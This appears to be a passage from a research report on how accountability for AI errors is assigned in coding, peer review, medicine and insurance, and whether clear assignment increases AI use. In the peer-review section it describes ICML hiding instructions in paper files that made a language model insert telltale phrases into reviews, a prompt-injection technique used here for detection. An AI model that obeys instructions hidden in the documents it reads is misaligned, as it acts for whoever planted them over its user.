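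| Autonomous eye diagnosis | No specialist checks each result | The vendor, if the clinic uses the system properly | The AI's result |
| High-risk AI in the EU | People the deployer chooses | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties | Logs of the system's operation |

### Who approves an AI's code

A coding agent is an AI that can write the code for a programming task. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to a project's shared code. Someone approves the request and merges the changes. If the code later fails, the company will want to know who should have caught the fault.

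*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) looks for accountability in providers' terms and in software controls. The terms set out who is responsible for the AI's output, while the controls determine what has to happen before a change can go through. The study covers 121 documents about four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the platforms they work on. Of these, 18 are policy documents from seven providers.

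The terms and the controls don't refer to each other, and in Cursor's case they conflict. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating whether to use any suggestion, but according to its documentation, the product makes that evaluation itself and records an approval if the change falls below a risk threshold set by the customer. An approval could therefore mean that a developer studied the change for an hour, that she approved it after two seconds, or that no person looked at it.

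Suppose a team receives 1,000 AI-written changes a month and sets the threshold so that the product approves 800 of them. If 1% of those 800 contain a serious fault, eight faulty changes go through without human review. Under the terms, the customer is still accountable for all 1,000. The terms apply between the provider and the customer, so they don't determine whether the developer who requested a change or the manager who set the threshold should be accountable within the company.

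Other tools require more human involvement when someone merges the code. One bars the agent from merging its own pull request, and another makes a person retry the action when the agent is running in automatic mode. The fourth only advises a check. Requiring a person to act doesn't ensure that she has judged the code, however. Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation that would show a user had carried out the evaluation the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not the reviewer's decision. Existing methods of tracing software can prove that a step ran and which account ran it, but not that a person examined the change.

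This gap existed before AI agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 code review comments at Microsoft in which 14% concerned defects and about twice as many concerned general improvements to the code. In another study of a single company, reviewers and programmers settled more than 80% of changes in at most one round of comments. Light review may be enough for small changes, but researchers who studied three large software projects found more defects after release in code that few people had helped review, including code where someone had approved changes without discussion.

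Farrag and Saber read what providers publish, which can't show how carefully developers work. It is also easy to be wrong when claiming that something is missing from hundreds of pages. After the first version appeared in August 2026, other readers checked eight such claims and refuted five. The September revision still includes the claim that no documented record shows the user's check. A second person independently classified the verification controls and mostly agreed with the original classification.

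A company could close part of the gap itself by labelling each approval with the person or product that made the judgement and asking the reviewer to note which tests she ran and which parts she read. Without a record like this, a careful reviewer can't prove that she was careful. She could invent the note, but a manager could compare it with the test records.

Strict terms don't seem to have kept most developers away from AI. Farrag and Saber describe earlier research that found the terms of nine coding tools all made users responsible for correctness. Alami and colleagues report that 84% of developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey used AI tools or planned to. Developers may not have read the terms, or may expect their employer to bear the consequences of errors. As with physicians, many could also be using AI in general but avoiding it for the riskiest changes.

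### What product managers keep for themselves

Product managers decide what a software product should do and coordinate the people who build it. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 to learn how they decide which tasks to hand to an AI. They quote one rule in the paper's subtitle: "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors".

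Under this rule, a manager can let an AI draft a product plan but still has to answer for it. The rule is clearer than Cursor's arrangement because the same person decides to delegate, judges the result and explains it to others. But it doesn't specify how closely she should read the draft, and a colleague can't tell from the plan whether she read it at all. Keeping accountability could also lead her to do more of the work herself than she needs to. The researchers had data on AI use for many of these managers, but they didn't compare managers who followed different accountability rules.

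### Peer review with and without AI

Peer review has a similar division of labour, since reviewers advise a conference on whether to accept other people's papers. The ICML conference created two tracks for reviewers for its 2026 meeting. The conservative track banned large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The permissive track let reviewers use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, as long as the service protected the paper's confidentiality. They couldn't ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or have it outline or write the review.

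The permissive track lets reviewers use AI to help them read, but not to make judgements for them. In the claims office, a similar rule would let the reviewer ask an AI to summarise the plumber's report but not to recommend whether to pay. This would keep the decision with the person who answers for it, but she would lose the help of an AI that judges some cases better than she does.

Both tracks leave the human reviewer responsible for the review, and ICML backed this with a penalty. To detect AI use, it hid instructions in the papers' files that told a language model to include particular phrases in any review it wrote. In March 2026, the organisers said they had rejected 497 papers because a reviewer linked to each paper had used AI on the conservative track after agreeing to the ban. These reviewers had also submitted papers of their own.

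The hidden text worked as a record of AI use because the conservative track's rule was simple. If a review on that track contained the phrases, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to an AI and copied the reply. The hidden text would not have caught a reviewer who typed her own questions to the AI or removed the phrases. The permissive track is much harder to police because a reviewer who asks an AI to explain a proof and one who asks it to find the flaw may submit the same review.

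The rejections show that some people use AI even when they have agreed not to and risk having a paper rejected. They don't show how much the ban reduced AI use, because ICML had no randomly chosen group of reviewers who didn't face that risk. ICML also considered reviewers' preferences when it assigned the tracks, so reviewers who disliked AI would have been more common on the conservative track. The ban required reviewers who would have benefited from AI to go without it, whether or not they feared blame.

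### Prescriptions that physicians check less over time

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes oversight that loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

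In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but in the second she can correct it only after the AI has issued it. In the last stage, physicians never see most cases, and the sample they review mainly helps to show whether the AI's overall error rate is rising.

The early stages can also miss rare problems. If the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200, the chance of at least one such mistake is only 39% among the first 100 patients and 92% among the first 500. A physician also has to notice the mistake. If nearly every prescription is correct, checking rarely finds anything and her attention drifts, as described earlier. The short list of mild treatments limits the harm from a missed error, which makes lighter checking easier to defend than for stronger drugs.

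This schedule sets out who checks prescriptions at each stage, but not who is liable if one harms a patient. In the first stage, the patient could try to hold the physician who approved the prescription responsible. In later stages, a physician reads only a sample of records. If the harmed patient's record was not in the sample, that physician made no decision about the patient and would be harder to hold responsible. A complete allocation would name the responsible party at each stage, especially once physicians stop approving each prescription.

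In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The company told Politico in January 2026 that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient is compensated, but it doesn't settle whether the company, a supervising physician or a pharmacist was at fault.

Patients in the pilot go to the AI directly, so a physician who fears liability can't avoid the AI case by case, though she could refuse to supervise it. The three stages can show how often physicians disagree with the AI. To measure how oversight affects use, the state would have to offer similar patients the same AI under different oversight arrangements.

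### A vendor that answers for its AI

Digital Diagnostics, a US company, has accepted liability for harm caused by its AI's diagnoses when a clinic uses the system properly and for its approved purpose, and it carries malpractice insurance. The AI examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without an eye specialist reading the images. US regulators authorised it in 2018, when the company was called IDx. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the makers of such systems should bear this liability.

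The American Medical Association takes a similar position on autonomous AI. Its policy is that developers are best placed to manage liability for a system's failure or misdiagnosis and should accept that liability in their agreements with users.

For a family doctor, this removes an obvious reason to avoid the tool. She isn't trained to read retinal photographs closely and can't check the AI's result, so holding her responsible for it would make her the liability sink described earlier. The vendor can improve the AI and knows its error rate. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the system detected about 87% of patients who had the disease at the level it was designed to find. If a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 have the disease at that level, the AI would miss about 13. An insurer can estimate the cost of such misses and set a premium.

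The vendor's promise covers only the AI's diagnoses. The clinic still has to take usable photographs, choose suitable patients and make sure that anyone with a positive result sees a specialist. A clinic would need to record these steps as well as the AI's result to show which party had failed.

Cursor's terms do the opposite, even though its product can also make a judgement that no person repeats. The difference may come from the task. The eye system answers one medical question under conditions its maker can specify, while a coding tool's output could end up in a game or a hospital's payment system, where an error would do very different amounts of harm. This makes the eye system's risk easier for a vendor to price. For the insurance company, this suggests asking its vendor to accept liability for something narrow, such as keeping the policy wording current, before liability for every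 wrong refusal.

We don't yet know whether vendor liability makes clinics use AI more. Clinics that adopt the eye system today also get faster results for patients and save some patients a separate appointment, so we can't tell from their decisions how much the vendor's liability contributed. A fair test would offer similar clinics the same system at the same price, with the vendor accepting liability at only some of them.

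### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides human oversight of a high-risk AI system between the provider, the company that supplies the system, and the deployer. The deployer corresponds to the customer Farrag and Saber call the "user".

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product and identify others for the deployer to carry out.

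Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

Suppose a company buys an AI that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The provider must let a recruiter see that a score may be wrong and override it. The company must choose a recruiter who understands the job and has the authority to override scores. The provider may have failed in its duty if the screen hides information the recruiter needs, but the company has failed in its own if the information is there and it gives the task to an untrained temp.

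The Act covers two parts of a workable review duty better than most workplace rules do, because the deployer must choose the overseers and give them real authority. It is less specific about time. The "support" it requires could include enough hours to read each application, but the Act sets no minimum, so a company could assign a competent recruiter far more applications than she can examine. The Act also does not require the company to make reporting an error as easy as approving the result.

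Regulators can fine either party for neglecting its duties, but the fine goes to the state. An applicant who wants compensation has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination. The Act therefore makes organisations accountable for setting up oversight but doesn't fully settle who is liable for a particular wrong decision. It also doesn't stop the company from disciplining the recruiter, so the company's legal duty to appoint her doesn't protect her from blame.

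The logs may show when the AI ran, what it produced, and perhaps that the recruiter changed a score. But if she accepted the score, they may not show whether she compared it with the application, just as an approval on a pull request may not show whether the reviewer checked the code. To get evidence that she checked, a company would have to collect more than the logs, for example by planting errors for her to find.

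Many uses of AI fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not handling household claims, so the insurance company in the running example would not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Farrag and Saber likewise find nothing in the classification that makes coding agents high-risk. In both cases, who is responsible depends mainly on contracts, company policy and general liability law.

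Even the covered companies don't have to comply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to record how often staff use and correct these systems, and how many errors get through. A company could then compare its results before and after it assigns oversight, although new AI models released in the meantime would make the comparison less certain.

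## Whether clear assignment recovers the value lost to non-use

Assigning review duties in advance can recover only the value that a company loses when its staff avoid AI for fear of blame. Judges and other professionals also lose a good deal by setting aside sound advice, but often for reasons other than blame. No published trial appears to have changed who answers for an AI's errors and then measured both AI use and output. The closest evidence comes from breast screening and eye care, where hospitals set the AI's role beforehand and got more out of their specialists' time.

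### What people lose by overriding good advice

The clearest estimate comes from bail hearings in a large US city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. They couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved, but they could estimate it from the records of more lenient judges because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

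On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among people released by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of facts it didn't have, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. Banning overrides would therefore prevent most of the harm but also lose the best judges' corrections. Counting overrides wouldn't identify those judges, because both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

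Research on other jobs has found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. They also cite a 2023 radiology study in which AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. A hospital can therefore fail to benefit from a good AI even when every radiologist looks at its output.

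### Why fear of blame explains only part of the loss

Fear of blame is a poor explanation for many of the judges' overrides. A judge who feared blame for a bad release would follow advice to detain and override advice to release. But in the election study described earlier, judges released about two thirds of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining.

The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to stronger warning signs. A promise of protection wouldn't correct these mistakes.

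After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low risk. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event that carried little information. But the judges may also have acted out of fear, to protect themselves, and court records can't distinguish the two explanations.

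People can also avoid a good AI because they misread its mistakes. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people judge an AI as they would a person, so they assume that an AI that fails an easy task must be bad at hard ones too. They tested a version of this idea with 905 current or expecting parents and a parenting-advice chatbot. Every participant saw real answers that were useless, but some were stranger than others. In their illustration, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more oddly, on baby food.

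Of the parents who saw the chatbot make odder mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable mistakes. Other parents had rated both kinds of mistaken answer as equally useless, and most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. No manager was judging the participants, so they avoided the chatbot because of what they believed about the AI.

An insurance reviewer might likewise stop using the AI after it addresses a refusal letter to the wrong person, even if it reads policy clauses well. Knowing its error rate on each type of claim might persuade her to use it again, but a new rule about who is accountable for errors probably wouldn't.

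It is hard to say how much of the value lost to non-use is due to fear of blame. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, being visible to an evaluator accounted for just under a third of the accuracy that workers lost by not always following the AI. But those workers were worried about their image, and there seems to be no comparable figure for fear of being blamed for errors.

### What the company stands to gain

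Suppose that fear of blame does keep the claims reviewers from using the AI, and that a clear allocation brings them back. The company's gain is then

net gain = added uses × time saved per use − added review time − cost of errors let through

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, reviewers use the AI's draft on 40% before the change and approve it unread. After the change, they use it on 70% and spend 6 minutes checking each draft. Each use saves 30 minutes, not counting the time spent checking.

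The 300 added uses save 150 hours. The checks take 70 hours, because they apply to all 700 AI-assisted claims and not just the 300 new ones. The company saves 80 hours overall, before counting errors. If each check took about 13 minutes, the saving would disappear.

If use rose only to 50%, the company would break even, because the 100 added uses would save 50 hours and the 500 checks would take 50 hours. A smaller rise would cost it time. If reviewers were already checking the first 400 drafts properly, only the added uses would need new checks. With 300 added uses, those checks would take 30 hours and the company would save 120 hours overall. The company therefore has to find out how much checking its staff already do before it can predict the gain.

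The time saved per use is also uncertain. Reviewers may have been avoiding the AI on the hardest claims, where its drafts need the most correction. If the added uses saved only 14 minutes each, the checks would cancel the whole gain.

To account for errors, suppose as before that reviewers get 10% of claims wrong by hand, 12% with unchecked drafts and 6% with checked drafts.

| | Claims by hand | Claims with AI | Wrong decisions | Hours saved |
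|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 600 | 400, unchecked | 108 | – |
| After, with checks | 300 | 700, checked | 72 | 80 |
| After, without checks | 300 | 700, unchecked | 114 | 150 |

Skipping the checks saves another 70 hours but lets through 42 more errors. The checks are worth the time if a wrong decision creates more than about 1 hour and 40 minutes of work for the company, and a single appeal could easily take longer than that.

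### Trials that come close to a direct test

A direct test of whether clear assignment recovers the lost value has to measure results as well as use. Albright found that official recommendations can change decisions, but Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct when judges facing an election followed an algorithm more often.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave some workers indemnity, a legal safe harbour or a no-blame rule, withheld it from others, and measured both use and output. Over time, Utah's prescription pilot changes who checks the AI, but it has no comparison group. Several ongoing trials cover parts of the question.

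Giuntella and colleagues (2026), in *Making Workers AI Ready*, plan to give about 3,000 US workers a writing or coding task and an optional AI tool. Half will first read that they are free to use AI and that their choice won't affect their pay. They will also read that many workplaces let employees use AI "while remaining responsible for the final output". The researchers will measure whether people use the AI, how long they take and how good their work is.

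The trial is large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point rise in AI use, half the rise the claims office needs to break even. A German version, *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)* (2026), will include up to 1,000 workers and record whether they belong to a union or have a works council, which could affect how safe they feel. Neither trial has posted results.

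Even a clear result would leave the main question open. The statement combines permission, a reminder about responsibility and a promise about pay, so the researchers won't be able to tell which of these changed people's behaviour. It also doesn't protect anyone from blame for an AI's mistake.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) varies the penalty for errors instead. Its 400 participants count objects in images, earning $0.25 for each right answer and losing $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one, depending on their group. The AI is right two thirds of the time. Participants click once to see its answer and again to adopt it, so the researchers can distinguish people who never look from people who look and disagree, which most of the accountability experiments described earlier couldn't do.

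The penalty is the same with or without the AI, so the blame multiplier is 1. In the models discussed earlier, a larger penalty of this kind makes an AI more attractive to people whose errors it reduces. Chupak and colleagues likewise predict that people will pay more for access to the AI as the penalty rises. They planned to finish in October 2026 but haven't posted results. The trial by Dharanikota and Ilango does vary who is responsible for the AI's errors, but it automatically shows the advice to everyone in its AI groups.

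One set of completed experiments combines liability with a choice about using AI. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, set up small markets for services such as repairs or medical care, where customers can't judge what they need. In some, experts could let a language model set their prices and choose treatments, and most did. Some markets also had a liability rule that required the expert to solve the customer's problem. This rule made markets between people more efficient.

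However, the experts always received a correct diagnosis, so the AI could cheat a customer but couldn't misread the problem. Nobody had to answer for an honest AI error, which is the kind the claims office mainly has to deal with.

### Breast screening with fixed reading duties

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading, without AI, or to screening in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

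The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists had to read the images before turning on the AI's marks. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

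| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists supported by AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with no significant increase in false alarms. The researchers counted readings and didn't measure time, but each AI-supported reading could have taken almost 80% longer without increasing total reading time.

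*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group screened with standard double reading. The difference is too small to show that AI reduced such cancers, but the result met the trial's test for being no worse. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%).

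The hospitals had settled who would read each image, when the readers would see the AI's marks and what they should do about the highest scores, so this is a good example of assigning checks in advance. But the comparison group had no AI, so the results combine the effect of these duties with the AI's skill at sorting images and finding suspicious areas. The researchers also didn't vary who would be accountable for a missed cancer.

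Radiologists in the AI group couldn't choose to work without the AI, which ruled out one kind of non-use. Most of the saving came from dropping the second reader for lower-risk images, which reduces the number of readings whether or not radiologists fear blame.

### Breast screening where AI was optional

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, where radiologists had more freedom. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could decide case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support. At least one of them used it for 260,739 women, but radiologists used it in only about 40% of individual readings.

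After adjusting for differences in cases and radiologists, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it. If the AI caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 200 cancers by not using it for the other 201,079 women.

However, the radiologists weren't choosing cases at random. The AI had classed 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53% in the other group. Perhaps radiologists avoided the AI when they were unsure, as Dai and Singh's model predicts. They may also have opened the AI viewer to get through easy cases quickly, since it labelled those cases in the worklist. The researchers adjusted for the AI's classification but couldn't observe why a radiologist chose one viewer over the other.

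The viewer also displayed a warning when a radiologist was about to clear an examination that the AI found highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Since about four in five accepted warnings were false alarms, many of the 1,156 rejections were probably correct, but we would need to follow those women's later health to know how many were mistakes.

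Comparing Sweden with Germany wouldn't show whether fixed duties work better than free choice, because the two programmes used different AI systems and Germany kept two readers for every examination. Other arrangements have also worked. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists without reducing cancer detection, and a Korean study in which single radiologists found 14% more cancers with AI support. Since AI seems to help under several divisions of work, the benefit is hard to attribute to any one of them.

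### An AI that completes visits by itself

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) measured output more directly, at an eye hospital in Bangladesh. The trial studied the autonomous eye-diagnosis system described earlier, from Abràmoff's company, Digital Diagnostics.

The researchers randomly divided 105 clinic days into two groups. In both groups, patients with diabetes who joined the trial had the AI examination. On 51 days, patients whom the AI cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, every patient in the trial saw one.

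On the days when the AI's result counted, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days.

| Diabetes patients | AI could complete visits | Specialists saw everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Visits with a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Visits completed by AI alone | 331 | 0 |
| Specialist visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.12 |

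The specialists saw the same number of these patients per hour in both groups, although the trial participants who reached them on AI days had more serious disease on average. All of the increase in visits came from the 331 that the AI completed alone.

The specialists didn't know which arm of the trial each day belonged to, and they didn't decide whether to use the AI. Fear of blame therefore couldn't make them avoid it, and the trial can't show whether less fear would lead doctors to use it more. The maker's promise to accept liability might make a hospital more willing to send patients home based on the AI's result, but Abramoff and colleagues don't discuss liability. Liability matters because the AI detected about 94% of the cases that human graders identified and missed the rest.

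The gain also depended on a queue. Patients came without appointments and far outnumbered the available places, so others could take the places the AI freed. An insurance company with no backlog would gain nothing from the 80 hours it saved unless it gave the reviewers other work.

### A trial that could settle the question

To separate the effect of accountability from the effect of automation, researchers would have to give every group the same AI and change only the accountability rules. The insurance company could randomly divide its review teams into four groups. It should assign whole teams rather than individual reviewers, because colleagues talk to each other and a manager would struggle to treat the same mistake differently within one team.

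| Group | Defined check | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | No | The company announces nothing |
| Check only | Yes | The company announces nothing |
| Reviewer answers | Yes | The reviewer |
| Company answers | Yes | The company, if the reviewer did the check |

Comparing the check-only teams with usual practice would show the effect of defining the check, and comparing them with each of the other two groups would show what assigning accountability adds. Managers would have to apply the rules in real appraisals so that reviewers faced consequences.

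The AI should draft a decision for every claim, even if the reviewer never opens the draft. The software in the German screening study similarly analysed every woman's images but showed the results only in the AI viewer. Experienced reviewers could then decide a random sample of claims again, without knowing each claim's group or whether anyone had used the AI. Their decisions would show which unused drafts were right, which the interview studies couldn't establish.

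The main outcome would be the share of correct drafts that reviewers ignored or overrode. The researchers would also need to measure the number and cost of wrong decisions and the total time spent on each claim, including appeals and managers' time. They should regularly ask reviewers how they expect their manager to treat an AI-assisted error. If AI use rose but these expectations stayed the same, reduced fear of blame probably would not explain the increase.

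If the company-answers teams used more of the correct drafts than the check-only teams, in less total time and with no more wrong decisions, clear assignment would have recovered some of the lost value. If the check-only teams did equally well, the company could define the check and leave its liability as it was. If the reviewer-answers teams made the fewest errors but often ignored correct drafts, the company would have to weigh accuracy against time.

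The panel would have to decide roughly 720 claims again in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 6%, and more if errors cluster within teams. The number of teams needed depends on how much their AI use normally varies. If it has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and three months of earlier records explain half of the variance, about 13 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise in use, the break-even point in the example.

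After those three months, the trial should run for at least a year. Policyholders may take months to appeal, and reviewers can't tell whether the company will keep its promise until some of them have made mistakes. A year would also show whether reviewers keep checking carefully once the announcement is no longer new. If the vendor updates the AI during that time, every team should get the new version on the same day.
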